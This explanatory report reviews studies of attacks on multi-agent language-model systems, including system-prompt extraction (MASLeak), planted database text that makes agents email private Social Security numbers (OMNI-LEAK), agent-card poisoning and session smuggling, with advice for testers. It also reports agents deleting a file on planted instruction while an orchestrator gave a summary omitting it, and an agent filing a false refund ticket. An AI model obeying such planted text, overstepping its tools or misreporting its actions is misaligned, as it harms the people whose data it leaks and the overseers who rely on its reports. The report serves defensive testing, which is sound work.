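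Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, add a test based on how the extracted text grows. Their attack rebuilds a prompt over many rounds. After each one, it computes

IG_i = (number of new distinct tokens in round i) / (number of distinct tokens after round i − 1)

A draft with 200 distinct tokens scores 0.02 if it gains four and 0.3 if it gains sixty. A real prompt is finite, so the score should fall towards zero as the attack recovers more of it. After each round, the attack also writes a short critique of what is missing. If the critiques stay much the same while the draft keeps gaining new words, the team concludes that the model is probably making things up, and the attack restarts with a different approach.

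Similarity scores can mislead. In an example from Li and colleagues, the original prompt tells an agent to open a user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them, while an altered version tells it to refuse all three tasks. The altered version scored 96.72 out of 100 on BERTScore, which uses a language model's internal representations to compare two texts word by word. A faithful version in a different format scored only 86.53.

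Measures that compare whole sentences do better, but they can also fail. In another of the team's examples, the target was a warehouse assistant with three tools and a set of rules for reordering stock. One attack produced only an empty stock report, with a note that the information was not available. The report had the right format but contained none of the tools or rules, yet it scored 82.91 for sentence similarity. Li and colleagues therefore also measure the share of the prompt's key terms, such as role names, technical terms and limits, that appear in the extracted text. The stock report contained 42.85% of them. Their own attack on GPT-4o averaged 75.07 for sentence similarity over 150 prompts, but recovered only 30.89% of the key terms.

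A tester who owns the system has better options, the simplest of which is to put a different meaningless string into each agent's prompt, task instructions and tool descriptions. No model could guess the string, so finding it in the output proves that the text came from that agent. Changing one rule and repeating the test gives similar evidence. If the tester raises the clinic's refund limit from fifty euros to sixty and the extracted limit changes with it, the extracted limit came from the agent's prompt.

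### Results on 810 generated systems

Wang and colleagues generated 810 multi-agent systems with AutoAgents, a program that designs a team of agents for a given task, using tasks from software development, finance and medicine. Each system had three to six agents. According to the team, more than 85% of real systems in four popular frameworks have that many. The agents were arranged in one of five topologies and used tools from a set of 21 public tools. Four language models ran the agents, and the team repeated each experiment three times with the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at zero.

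The table shows the average results. Similarity is how close the extracted text is in meaning to the original. Exact match is the share of cases in which the extracted text contains the entire original, ignoring punctuation. The agent count is measured by an F1 score, which penalises both missed and invented agents. Topology similarity starts at 1 and falls with the number of changes needed to turn the reconstructed diagram into the real one. The last column shows how well a language model guessed the configuration from the system's general purpose, without access to the system. These guesses come from a smaller comparison, so that column is only a rough guide.

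| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.1-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, similarity | 0.728 | 0.853 | 0.775 | 0.723 | 0.210 |
| System prompt, exact match | 0.573 | 0.724 | 0.597 | 0.523 | 0.000 |
| Task instructions, similarity | 0.760 | 0.890 | 0.727 | 0.846 | 0.124 |
| Task instructions, exact match | 0.644 | 0.802 | 0.598 | 0.665 | 0.000 |
| Tools correctly identified | 0.352 | 0.567 | 0.711 | 0.442 | 0.146 |
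| Agent count | 0.944 | 0.986 | 0.989 | 0.988 | 0.371 |
| Topology similarity | 0.868 | 0.904 | 0.890 | 0.887 | 0.427 |
| Average of the seven | 0.696 | 0.818 | 0.755 | 0.725 | 0.182 |

The guess worked better than the alternatives the team tried. Four existing attacks, which the team extended to pass from agent to agent, scored between 0.010 and 0.091. According to the earlier version of the paper, these attacks had the blank form and the copying instruction but no invented example from the right field, so the comparison mostly confirms the value of the example. It doesn't show how MASLeak compares with another attack built for multi-agent systems, because all four were originally designed for single models.

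Agents revealed their tools less reliably than their prompts. Wang and colleagues explain that models, especially weaker ones, are poor at identifying which tools they have and sometimes make some up.

Results also varied widely between otherwise similar systems, which the averages don't show. In chains running on LLaMA-3.1-70B, the similarity for task instructions was 0.757 in finance but 0.245 in software, even though the similarity for system prompts in the same software chains was 0.927. A tester can't predict the result for one system from the average for its model.

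When the attack failed, it usually retrieved nothing. In the cases where it retrieved something, the similarity score for system prompts was higher, at 0.991 with GPT-4o and 0.850 with Qwen-2.5-72B, the lowest of the four models. Excluding failures raises the score, but an attacker can exclude them too, because a missing form is visible in the final output. The attacker can then put some trust in the remaining results.

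Wang and colleagues also sampled the cases where the attack did worst, with an average score below 0.1. GPT-4o had mostly refused to reveal the information or to pass on the request. Agents using the weaker GPT-4o-mini revealed the information but lost it before the final output. A stronger model seems to be better both at refusing the attack and at carrying it out, but the second ability mattered more in these tests, since GPT-4o leaked the most overall.

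Making outputs more random, with a temperature of 1, reduced the average leakage score from 0.743 to 0.651 and exact matches for system prompts from 0.623 to 0.450. Agents prompted to reason step by step before answering leaked slightly more, with averages of 0.771 and 0.778 for two such techniques. Summaries or filters between the agents weakened the attack but didn't stop it. The same was true of standard injection defences, even when every agent had them.

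### Reading the 87% and the 92%

The paper's abstract reports success rates of 87% for extracting system prompts and task instructions and 92% for extracting the system's architecture "in most cases", but both figures are easy to misread.

In the results by model, the 87% matches only the average of GPT-4o's two similarity scores, 0.853 and 0.890. Across all four models, similarity averages 0.79. The exact-match score is a fairer estimate of how many prompts the attack copies completely, at about 64 in 100 across the four models and 76 in 100 for GPT-4o alone. Reading the 87% as the share of prompts copied would overestimate the attack considerably.

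Exact match is also an imperfect measure. In one of the team's examples, the attack recovered a financial analyst agent's entire prompt except the last sentence, which told the agent to impress its customers. Exact match counts this as a failure, though a competitor would lose little without that sentence. It also counts an extracted text as a success if it contains the whole original plus an invented paragraph. The true rate of useful copies probably lies between the exact match and similarity scores, and closer to similarity for short prompts.

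The 92% is close to 0.93, the average of the agent count and topology similarity scores over all four models. The agent count is very accurate. The topology score looks less impressive because a model scored 0.427 by guessing, since many systems of three to six agents have similar shapes. The attack still does much better than guessing, but a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of the diagrams were right.

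These two measures also raise the average of the seven. Without them, the four models' averages range from 0.61 to 0.77 instead of 0.70 to 0.82. The lower range is more relevant to a developer who cares mostly about the text of the prompts.

Wang and colleagues also rebuilt the systems from the extracted configurations and gave the copies the same tasks as the originals. The outputs had an average similarity of 0.93. GPT-5, acting as judge, scored the originals and the copies almost equally on a scale from 0 to 5, with 3.94 and 3.82 for GPT-4o, and 2.02 and 2.10 for LLaMA-3.1-70B. The missing parts of the prompts therefore did little harm to the copies, but this doesn't show that the prompts were valuable. Two systems that run on the same model and do the same task might produce similar outputs even with rather different instructions, and the team didn't test a copy built from guessed prompts.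 They acknowledge that the commercial damage from a leak depends on other things, such as market size and any private assets that the attack can't reach.

### CrewAI and Coze

The team also tried the attack on twenty applications designed for practical use. Ten were official examples published by CrewAI, for tasks such as planning a surprise trip or analysing stocks. The team ran these on its own computers and could check the results because the configurations are public. The average extraction score was 0.792. Nine of the ten scored above 0.8, but a screenplay-writing application scored only 0.227, and the attack recovered none of its task instructions. For two recruitment applications, the attack recovered nearly all the prompts but none of the tools.

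The other ten ran on Coze, a commercial platform that hides configurations from users. The team recruited specialists to build new applications because checking results on existing ones would have required the owners' prompts, and because they didn't want to attack other people's products. The specialists knew nothing about the attack and modelled their work on the twenty most popular Coze applications, which typically have three to six agents in a chain. The average score was 0.814, ranging from 0.472 for a symptom logger to 1.000 for a financial goal manager.

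Some of the published results look wrong. The CrewAI marketing application and a Coze application for daily routines have identical scores on all seven measures, to three decimal places. Another pair, a book writer on CrewAI and a team manager on Coze, match on six of the seven. Unrelated applications are very unlikely to match this closely by chance, and a copying error seems the most likely cause. Leaving out the two doubtful Coze rows changes Coze's average only from 0.814 to 0.809.

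The Coze test shows that the platform didn't block the attack in 2025. It is weaker evidence about valuable commercial products, whose owners may have longer prompts, private tools and their own checks. Both sets also had fixed topologies, like the generated systems.

### Longer prompts and newer models

The prompts in the published examples from CrewAI and Coze are only a few sentences long, but those in real products are often much longer. Li and colleagues tested a simple extraction attack on GPT-4o with prompts ranging from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000, the longest of which came from real commercial services. All their measures of success declined as the prompts got longer. Extraction also became harder when ordinary software removed the model's reasoning and tool records and returned only the final answer.

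Length should be a bigger obstacle in a chain, because every later agent has to copy the earlier entries. With six agents and 4,000 tokens each, the last agent would have to reproduce about 24,000 tokens. An attacker could ask for one section of each prompt at a time, but this would take more queries. MASLeak reports the size of its attack text only for its own test systems, where it took up 41.7% of the text that agents typically exchange.

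The four main models all date from 2024. An appendix adds Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 2025 model, which averaged 0.788, and the small Mistral-7B, which averaged 0.611. No independent group seems to have published a replication of the attack on models from 2026.

The nearest evidence is Zheng and colleagues' extraction of the subagents' prompts in Claude Code, which then ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The main agent could try again after the subagents refused, whereas a MASLeak query has one chance with each agent. This could matter more with newer models. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on 41 commercial models, extracting the prompt took an average of 4.8 turns of conversation for models available only through their makers' interfaces, compared with 1.3 for models that volunteers had modified. An attacker can converse with the third agent in a chain only by sending a new query through the first two each time.

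Wang and colleagues argue that the weakness will last because MASLeak relies on abilities that agents need for their work: following instructions, learning from examples and completing patterns. They note that the attack worked on six models of very different sizes. The argument is plausible for copying the form, which better models should do more accurately. It is weaker for disclosing the prompt, since developers can train a model to refuse such requests, and refusals already caused most of the sampled failures with GPT-4o. Newer models could leak more or less through such a chain, depending on whether copying or refusing has improved faster, so each model needs to be tested.

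### Running the test on one's own system

Wang and colleagues give their code and test systems only to academic researchers, so most companies will have to write their own queries. Unlike the attacker, a tester inside the company can read the internal messages, and so can measure each of the three factors separately instead of looking only at the final output.

Suppose a tester sends 50 queries to the complaints chain and checks what happens to the writing agent. The request reaches the agent in 46 runs and the agent reveals its prompt in 41 of them, but the prompt appears in the final output only three times, for an overall success rate of 6%. The tester finds in the logs that the prompt is usually removed by ordinary software that cuts every reply to 150 words. If a developer later removes the limit because patients complain about short replies, the success rate could rise to 82%. If the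 request had instead reached the writing agent in only three runs because the review agent kept ignoring it, the rate would still have been 6%, but removing the word limit would have made little difference.

The tester should use the product's model and temperature, vary the invented examples, and test each kind of information separately, because a system that guards its prompts may still reveal its list of tools.

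A test with no successes doesn't prove that the system is safe. If each query has a 2% chance of success, 50 independent queries will all fail about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). An attacker who sends 100 such queries would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

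## Testing whether one misled agent can make others hand over private data

An attacker who uses MASLeak steals the developer's instructions and reads them in the system's answer. Stealing patients' records is harder, because a well-built system checks that the person asking has permission to see them. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of the same name that gets around this check. The attacker plants text where an agent will read it and waits for someone with permission to see the records to ask a question. The agents then fetch the records and send them out.

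### The attack step by step

The team built a small personnel system like those companies use to query their data in plain language. An orchestrator receives each question and can pass work to a database agent, which turns questions into database queries, and to a notification agent, which writes and sends emails. Only the orchestrator knows that both exist. The database has a public table of employees and their departments, and a private table with their Social Security numbers. When an ordinary user asks a question, the database agent can't open the private table or see that it exists. For a privileged user, such as a personnel manager, it can query both tables.

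The attacker has no such privilege but can get text into the public table. Naik and colleagues do not specify how. A junior employee might have the right to add rows, or a customer might submit a complaint that the company's software files automatically. In the tests, the planted text was in one employee's department name, a field that accepts text of any length.

The planted text has no effect until a privileged user asks an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in. The database agent looks up the answer and reads the planted text along with the department names. The text contains instructions to collect all the Social Security numbers and have them emailed to a certain address. If the agent obeys, it queries the private table and returns the numbers to the orchestrator with a request to forward them. The orchestrator then passes the list to the notification agent, which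 emails it to the attacker.

The attacker has to mislead only the database agent directly, because the other two agents act on what it returns. The paper's formal appendix gives a slightly different order, in which the orchestrator reads the planted text in the database agent's first answer and then sends that agent back for the private records. A tester should therefore look in the logs for any query for private records during the original lookup, and for an unexpected second request.

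### Why access control didn't prevent the theft

The access control worked against the attacker. If the attacker logs in and asks for the numbers, the request fails however it is worded, because software outside the model enforces the limit. OWASP recommends this arrangement.

But the control checks only whose session it is. During the theft the session belongs to the personnel manager, who is allowed to see Social Security numbers, so the query looks legitimate. The database has no record that the query came from a row of the public table. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

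The clinic could have the same weakness. Suppose a patient plants text in the booking form's box for the reason for the visit. If a receptionist without access to medical files asks who is coming tomorrow, an agent that reads the text can't fetch any files. But when a doctor asks, the agents work with the doctor's access rights, and the text could make them open every file the doctor may see, so the attacker gains most when the person asking has wide access.

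### Why the other agents cooperate

In the team's system, the orchestrator's prompt instructed it to verify the agents' responses and combine them into a polished answer, but didn't cover responses that contain requests. The orchestrator normally acts on what its agents return, and sending an email was one of the two things it could ask for.

In an experiment in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), one agent asked another to run a malicious command on a computer. Every model tested ran it, without any prompt injection against the second agent. The paper concludes that models seem to apply different security rules to other agents than to people or tools. The experiment dates from mid-2025, and newer models may behave better.

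*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) demonstrated earlier that agents can be made to pool stolen data. The attack's planted text contains a blank note that agents fill in as they pass the text along. A web-reading agent picks up the text, a database agent adds internal records to the note, and a coding agent writes a program that sends the note to the attacker's server. At least three agents have to obey the text, and, as in MASLeak, each has to copy it for the next. Copying can make the attack less reliable. In systems of more than three agents that shared all their messages, a simpler version without copying stole data about 8% more often on average. When agents saw only part of the message history, that version had trouble getting past the second agent. The full results cover only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, although preliminary tests on Claude showed similar weaknesses. OMNI-LEAK avoids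 the copying problem because the database agent has to pass on only the numbers and a short request.

### Five models, 3,000 runs each

Naik and colleagues tested five models from 2025, using one model for all the agents in each system. They excluded two smaller models that couldn't reliably answer simple questions even without an attack.

The team wrote ten attacks. Three presented the theft as a step that the agent had to finish before it could answer the user, three as an audit or compliance rule, and three as part of a compulsory format for the answer. The tenth combined these approaches. Each attack had two versions. In one, the attacker knew the name of the private table and supplied the exact query. In the other, the attacker didn't know how the database was organised and simply asked for the numbers. The databases held 5, 20 or 100 employees. With five ordinary questions and ten repetitions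 of everything, this gives

10 attacks × 2 versions × 3 databases × 5 questions × 10 repetitions = 3,000 runs per model

A run counted as a success only if the right numbers reached the attacker's address. Runs in which the agents fetched the numbers but sent them to a mistyped address, or never sent them, counted as failures, so the results probably understate how often private data reached an agent that shouldn't have had it.

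The team reports the expected number of queries per successful attack, which is the number of runs divided by the number of successes, rounded up. A value of 17 means about 30 leaks in 500 runs, or 6%. The table gives the range over the three databases, and its last column shows how often the user still got a correct answer to the ordinary question. Without an attack, this was 92% to 100%.

| Model | Queries per leak, table name known | Queries per leak, table name unknown | Correct answers under attack |
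|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 | 72% to 87% |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 | 62% to 76% |
| gpt-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 | 62% to 78% |
| o4-mini | One leak in 1,500 runs | No leaks | 76% to 91% |
| claude-sonnet-4 | No leaks | No leaks | 94% to 95% |

Other tables in the paper give 13 instead of 9 for gpt-4.1-mini and 33 instead of 17 for gemini-2.5-flash. The breakdown by attack type fits the lower figures.

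Hiding the database's layout slowed the attacks but didn't stop them. They probably still worked because the database agent's prompt told it to list the tables before every query, which let it find the private table without the attacker's help. The size of the database made no consistent difference, so a successful attack on the largest one leaked 100 people's numbers about as easily as an attack on the smallest leaked five.

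Planted text caused wrong answers much more often than it leaked data. With gemini-2.5-flash, 24% to 38% of answers were wrong, while about 5% to 12% of runs leaked data. Some of the errors probably occurred because one question asked for the longest department name and the planted text was itself a very long department name. Even so, a company that investigates strange answers to routine questions might find the planted text before it causes a leak.

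The success of an attack also depended heavily on its wording, so a tester who tries only one kind can easily conclude that a vulnerable system is safe. Against gpt-4.1, the three attacks that imposed a format leaked data once in 900 runs, while the combined attack needed 9 to 25 queries per leak. On the largest database, with the table name unknown, gpt-4.1 leaked data in nine of 500 runs (1.8%), but the combined attack produced five of those leaks in 50 runs (10%). Against gemini-2.5-flash, the compliance attacks usually worked several times as often as those that claimed to block the user's request.

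### The zero for claude-sonnet-4

In the logs, claude-sonnet-4 consistently identified the planted text as suspicious. In one run, the database agent reported that an entry appeared to be a malicious injection, ignored it and correctly gave the longest department name.

The same model, claude-sonnet-4, leaked more often when the attack didn't rely on the notification agent. Naik and colleagues also tested a system without that agent, where nearly identical planted text told the database agent to copy the private numbers into the public table, which the attacker can read. The model leaked once in 9 to 12 queries if the attack named the private table, and once in 78 to 500 if it didn't. The team suspects that Anthropic trained the model to recognise phishing, so that a suspicious email address alerts it to the attack, but they didn't test this explanation.

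For a clinic, finding no leaks through email doesn't rule out leaks through the other channels in the inventory. Any field that an agent can write and patients can read, such as appointment notes, needs its own test. Medical data may not be safer than personnel data. In a small preliminary experiment with a single database agent and tables of diagnoses and insurance numbers, claude-sonnet-4 leaked once in seven queries.

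### A strong orchestrator with weak agents

To save money, a developer might use a robust model as the orchestrator and cheaper ones for the other agents. The team tested this with claude-sonnet-4, its most resistant model, as the orchestrator and gpt-4.1-mini, its weakest, as the other agents. The system leaked once in 14 to 16 queries when the attack named the private table, and once in 6 to 9 when it didn't. With gpt-4.1-mini in every role, it leaked once in 4 to 6 queries when the attack named the table, and once in 7 to 9 when it didn't. At best, the strong orchestrator made the attack about three times as hard, and it provided no visible protection when the attack didn't name the table.

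This happened because the database agent, gpt-4.1-mini, rewrote the planted instruction in its own words when it replied, which removed the signs of an attack. Claude-sonnet-4 then received a list of numbers with a plain request to forward it. It never saw the original text, which it might well have recognised as an attack.

The opposite arrangement, with claude-sonnet-4 as the database and notification agents and gpt-4.1-mini as the orchestrator, was much safer. It leaked about eight times in 3,000 runs, always with attacks that named the private table. Naik and colleagues suggest that the agents that read the planted text may matter more than the orchestrator. They tested only one pair of models, so the size of the difference may not hold for others. Still, a developer who can make only a few agents robust should probably start with the ones that read outside text, which in the clinic are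 the records agent, the billing agent and the orchestrator itself.

### Reading a low success rate

Naik and colleagues point out that one leak in 500 queries could mean a leak within five days at a company of 100 people. If each person asks one question a day, the company asks 500 questions in five days, and the first leak takes 500 questions on average.

The expected wait is an average, and the first leak can come earlier or later. The chance of at least one leak in n independent queries is

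1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance of a leak per query. With p = 1/500 and n = 500, the result is about 63%. The chance passes 50% after 347 questions, or three and a half days. The table shows how the chance grows at 100 questions a day.

| Leak rate per query | After 1 day | After 5 days | After 15 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 18% | 63% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 78% | 95% |
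| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 14% | 26% |

The calculation assumes that every question gives the attack a chance to work. This was roughly true in the experiments, because a privileged user asked every question and all five questions concerned the column with the planted text. In a real company, only some people can open private data, and many of their questions don't involve the planted row. Suppose 12 doctors at the clinic each ask ten questions a day, and one question in twenty brings up the planted text. That makes six exposures a day, and if 1 in 500 succeeds, the expected wait is 83 days instead of five. An attacker can shorten the wait by planting text in many rows or in a field that people often ask about. The text also stays in the database until somebody removes it, so the attacker can wait.

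A result of no leaks needs similar care. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n for small rates. For claude-sonnet-4's 3,000 runs, the limit is about 0.1%, or one leak in 1,000 queries. At that rate, a company with 100 exposures a day would expect its first leak after ten days.

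The single leak from o4-mini is a rate of 0.03%, with an upper limit of about 0.16%. A model with a true rate of 0.03% would show no leaks in 37% of such tests, so the absence of leaks from claude-sonnet-4 doesn't establish that it is safer than o4-mini. Claude-sonnet-4 also answered correctly much more often, which is stronger evidence that it ignored the planted text.

These limits apply only to the attacks tested. The 3,000 runs repeated ten attacks in two versions each, which gives little evidence about other wordings. A determined attacker would try new wordings and keep any that worked.

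### Evidence from 2026

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the OMNI-LEAK tests on models from 2026. The closest study in design, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), tested a system of six agents that analyse financial documents. Text planted in tool outputs made an agent act outside its permitted role in 43% of attempts, and injections through messages between agents did so in 31%. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from Naik and colleagues' email tests, where the weakest model leaked about once in four queries at worst, because Paul and Nandy counted any action outside an agent's role, even if no data leaked. They also rewrote attack texts that failed in early rounds and reported the highest rate among three models. Those models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, date from 2024, so the figures don't show how current models perform.

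*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a case with newer models. Minimax-M3, directing four agents that ran on Minimax-M2.5, was asked to summarise advice on Python programming from a local page. The page contained a planted instruction to delete a file. The first agent read the page and deleted the file. A second agent, assigned to verify the first one's work, fetched the same page, confirmed the headings and topics, and carried out the same instruction. The orchestrator accepted both responses and gave the user a confident summary that didn't mention the deletion. This was one run and no private data leaked, but it shows that a second agent is a poor check if it reads the same planted text as the first.

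Other tests of recent models involve no orchestrator, but they suggest that the underlying weakness persists. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports attacks that plant false entries in an agent's memory. Those aimed at stealing data succeeded in 21 of 90 trials with GPT-5.4 and 12 of 90 with Gemini 3.1. Like text planted in a database row, a false memory can stay in place until it is useful to the attacker.

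*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) shows why a developer can't choose the safest model from a single ranking. In its tests, an attacking model adjusted its approach over several turns. When the defending model had to protect a secret from the session, Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 38 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in 14 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12. When the attacker instead forged a claim of authority, such as an updated score from a reviewer, Opus never failed, GPT-5.4 failed once and Gemini failed 47 times. In one contest, Opus refused a direct request for a password but later included it in an explanation. OMNI-LEAK combines both situations because its planted text often claims authority in order to obtain a secret, and neither ranking alone predicts how a model would do against it.

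### Running the test on one's own system

The tester needs a copy of the system with invented records, an email address that stands in for the attacker's, and an account with the same rights as the staff who see private data. A tester who uses only an ordinary account will find that access control works and may wrongly report that the system is safe. Each invented record should contain a unique string so that software can find it in messages, logs and outgoing mail.

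Tests should resemble real use. In Naik and colleagues' tests, users asked one question per run, but staff often work in long conversations. In a sample of eight cases from *ClawSafety* (2026), attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 50% of the time in 10-turn conversations and 77.5% of the time in 64-turn ones. For GPT-5.1, the rate rose from 75% to 95%. Names can matter too. In eight data-theft cases with Sonnet 4.6, the agent's output contained all 40 planted marker strings when the people in the scenario had names, but only 19 when they were identified by role. A test with placeholders such as "Manager A" could make the system look safer than it is.

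As in the MASLeak test, the tester should count how often each step succeeds. Suppose planted text reaches the clinic's records agent in 1,000 runs. The agent fetches private files in 100 of them, the orchestrator forwards the files in two, and both emails go out. The final leak rate is 0.2%, but the records agent obeyed the attacker in 10% of runs. In the other 98 runs where it fetched files, they still reached the orchestrator and the logs.

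Counting results separately for each step also makes it possible to study rare leaks with fewer full runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the whole chain leaks in fewer than 1 in 500 runs takes about 1,500 runs without a leak, and showing the same for 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The tester can instead save the records agent's replies from the 100 runs in which it obeyed and feed each one to the orchestrator 20 times, which gives 2,000 trials of the second step without repeating the first. These replies have to come from the agent itself, because a tester who writes them by hand will probably make the malicious request too obvious, whereas gpt-4.1-mini's paraphrases looked ordinary enough to get past claude-sonnet-4.

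## Demonstrations on commercial platforms and agent protocols

Naik and colleagues ran OMNI-LEAK on a system they had built themselves, and most of the MASLeak tests also used purpose-built systems. Many companies instead use a large vendor's platform and accept most of its default settings. Security researchers have tried similar attacks on such platforms and on the protocols that connect agents. They attacked applications they had set up for the purpose and reported no victims. Several work for companies that sell protection against such attacks. Their reports show attacks that worked but give no success rates, so they are better evidence that a leak is possible than of how likely it is.

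### Extracting instructions from agents on Amazon Bedrock

Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes an attack on Amazon Bedrock Agents, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for building and running agents. Bedrock calls its orchestrator a supervisor and the agents under it collaborators. The supervisor chooses the next agent during the run, so Bedrock is closer to the clinic's system than the fixed topologies in the MASLeak tests are.

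The team attacked a sample application that AWS publishes for its workshops. In it, a supervisor agent directs three collaborators, which forecast energy use, advise on solar panels and reduce peak loads. All the agents ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model. The attacker was an ordinary user of the chat window. The team kept Bedrock's default prompts and left two protections, Guardrails and pre-processing, switched off.

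The attacker first finds out how the application routes requests. In Supervisor Mode, every request goes to the supervisor. In Supervisor with Routing Mode, a small router sends complex or ambiguous requests to the supervisor and simple ones straight to a collaborator, which answers the user itself. The attacker has to word later messages for whichever agent reads them first.

The default prompts reveal which mode is in use. The router's prompt lists the collaborators under a fixed label, while the supervisor's prompt describes a tool for sending messages to other agents. Unit 42 wrote a message with separate instructions for each case, so the visible reply depended on which feature was in the receiving agent's prompt. A developer who rewrites the default prompts might defeat this step, but an attacker could still try both kinds of message.

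Next, the attacker finds out which collaborators exist. The supervisor's default prompt forbids it to disclose information about its tools or agents, so the team asked in general terms what tasks each collaborator could handle, on the pretext of learning which requests to submit. The supervisor described the collaborators' purposes but not their exact names, and the attacker needed only the purposes. The same message worked in both modes because it fell outside any one collaborator's field, so the router would pass it to the supervisor.

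In Supervisor Mode, the attacker reaches an agent by referring to its function and asking the supervisor to pass on the enclosed text unchanged. In the routing mode, the message only has to look like a request in that agent's field. Unlike MASLeak's query, the text doesn't have to copy itself from agent to agent, because at most one agent stands between the attacker and the target.

The solar panel agent then described its role, capabilities and working rules in its own words. The peak load agent listed its tools, with the purpose, required inputs and expected outputs of each. Both answers would score zero on an exact-match test, but they reveal most of what someone copying the agents would want to know. Unit 42 didn't measure how closely the answers matched the original prompts, so it's unclear how complete the leak was.

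The team also showed how an attacker who learns about a tool could misuse it. The solar panel agent can open support tickets for faults it can't resolve. In the test, it opened a false ticket requesting a refund for the attacker, and the tool's log contained the attacker's wording. A clinic whose billing agent can open refund requests should test for the same problem.

### What the built-in protections changed

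AWS suggested turning on the Guardrails filter for prompt attacks, and Unit 42 confirmed that it stopped every attack in the study. Guardrails check inputs and outputs separately from the agents' own prompts. AWS says the default pre-processing prompt, which screens requests before the agents start work, also mitigates the attack. Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself.

The finding about Guardrails is fairly credible because it runs against Unit 42's commercial interest. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, whose own product for protecting AI applications, Prisma AIRS, appears in the same post. But the team wrote its attacks for an unprotected application and reports no attempt to reword them to get past the filter. Success in the OMNI-LEAK tests depended heavily on wording, so a filter that stops a handful of messages may miss others.

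Developers can set different Guardrails for different agents. A tester should therefore note which agents have the filter and repeat the attack in new wording with the filter on. Testing with the filter off is still useful because it shows what the agents would reveal if an attack got past it.

### What agent cards disclose by design

Bedrock's default prompt tells the supervisor to conceal its collaborators. The Agent2Agent (A2A) standard requires a remote agent to publish an agent card, a small structured file that describes the agent so that other agents can find it and decide what to send it. The card is usually at a standard address on the agent's web domain, though clients can also find it through a catalogue or have its address set in advance.

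The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines the card's contents. Version 1.0 still appears to be current, since MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* list it for a release dated 2 November 2026. The table compares what the specification makes public with what it leaves to the agent's operator.

| Information | Treatment in A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Agent's name, description and version | Required in the public card |
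| Skills, each with a name, a detailed description and keywords | Required in the public card |
| Service address and accepted types of input and output | Required in the public card |
| Example requests, operator's name, login methods | Optional in the public card |
| Additional skills, usage limits, settings for one organisation | Allowed in an extended card for authenticated callers |
| System prompt, internal plans, memory, tool implementations | Agents can work together without sharing them |

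An attacker can thus learn an agent's role and main abilities without any prompt injection. The card doesn't have to include the prompt, but its descriptions are free text, and a careless developer can put too much in them. If the clinic published a card for its records agent with a skill called "find chemotherapy letters and tell scheduling how long to book", a competitor could learn part of the workflow, and an attacker would know which agent to target. The specification recommends leaving out credentials and internal implementation details, but doesn't require it.

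If the clinic publishes a card for each of its four agents, an outsider can also count the agents and begin to guess the topology, two of the things MASLeak tries to extract. A single card for the orchestrator would reveal less, provided the skills it listed didn't describe the agents behind it.

The agent must authenticate the caller before sending the extended card, and may send different versions to different callers. This keeps details from strangers, but not from a business partner with a valid login or an attacker who has taken over the partner's agent.

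*Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, criticises A2A for exposing all of an agent's capabilities during discovery. This overstates the problem in A2A 1.0, where an agent can reserve some skills for its extended card. The draft would go further and let an agent disclose selected parts of its card. It isn't a standard, and the IETF's *SD Agent* shows that another draft has replaced it.

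A2A agents can also expose credentials, depending on how their operators choose to send them. During a task, a remote agent may ask its client for authorisation, such as an access token. The specification recommends sending this over a separate secure channel. If operators agree to send it in the agents' messages instead, every agent along the chain may be able to read it. For example, if the insurer's claims agent passes a claim to a bank's payment agent that needs a token from the clinic, a token sent back along the chain would pass through the insurer's agent. The specification recommends tokens that only the requesting agent can use and, if they contain sensitive information, encrypting them so that only that agent can read them.

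A malicious operator can also hide instructions in a card, because the client's model may read it when deciding where to send a task. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates this attack. A version republished by Semiconductor Engineering adds that the injected text can cause the system to send users' sensitive data to an attacker's address.

Operators can sign cards cryptographically, which lets a client detect later changes. But a malicious operator can also sign a poisoned card. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) advises developers to treat every card as untrusted input and to decide separately whether to give work to the organisation that signed it.

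### A remote agent that asks too many questions

The clinic's agents could also leak information after they connect to a remote agent. In one such attack, which Unit 42 calls agent session smuggling, a malicious remote agent accepts an ordinary task and uses the open conversation to extract information from the agent that sent the task (*AIエージェントが暴走するとき*, 2025, in Japanese).

In the demonstration, a user asked a financial assistant to retrieve an investment portfolio and profile, and then prepare a briefing on AI market news. The financial assistant passed the news request to a remote research assistant, which the attacker controlled. Before answering, the research assistant asked apparently harmless clarifying questions. In its replies, the financial assistant gradually disclosed its system instructions, its tools and their input formats, and its entire conversation with the user.

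The financial assistant's log has 17 entries between the original request and the final answer. They alternate between calls and responses, making about eight exchanges. The team could see them because it used a developer's interface. In an ordinary chat window, the user would probably have seen only the news briefing.

The attack works because asking for clarification is normal. The A2A specification includes a task state for an agent that needs more input. The financial assistant therefore has to judge from the content of each question whether the research assistant needs the answer. A skilled attacker can start with reasonable questions, such as which companies to cover, and move in small steps to unreasonable ones about the financial assistant's tools.

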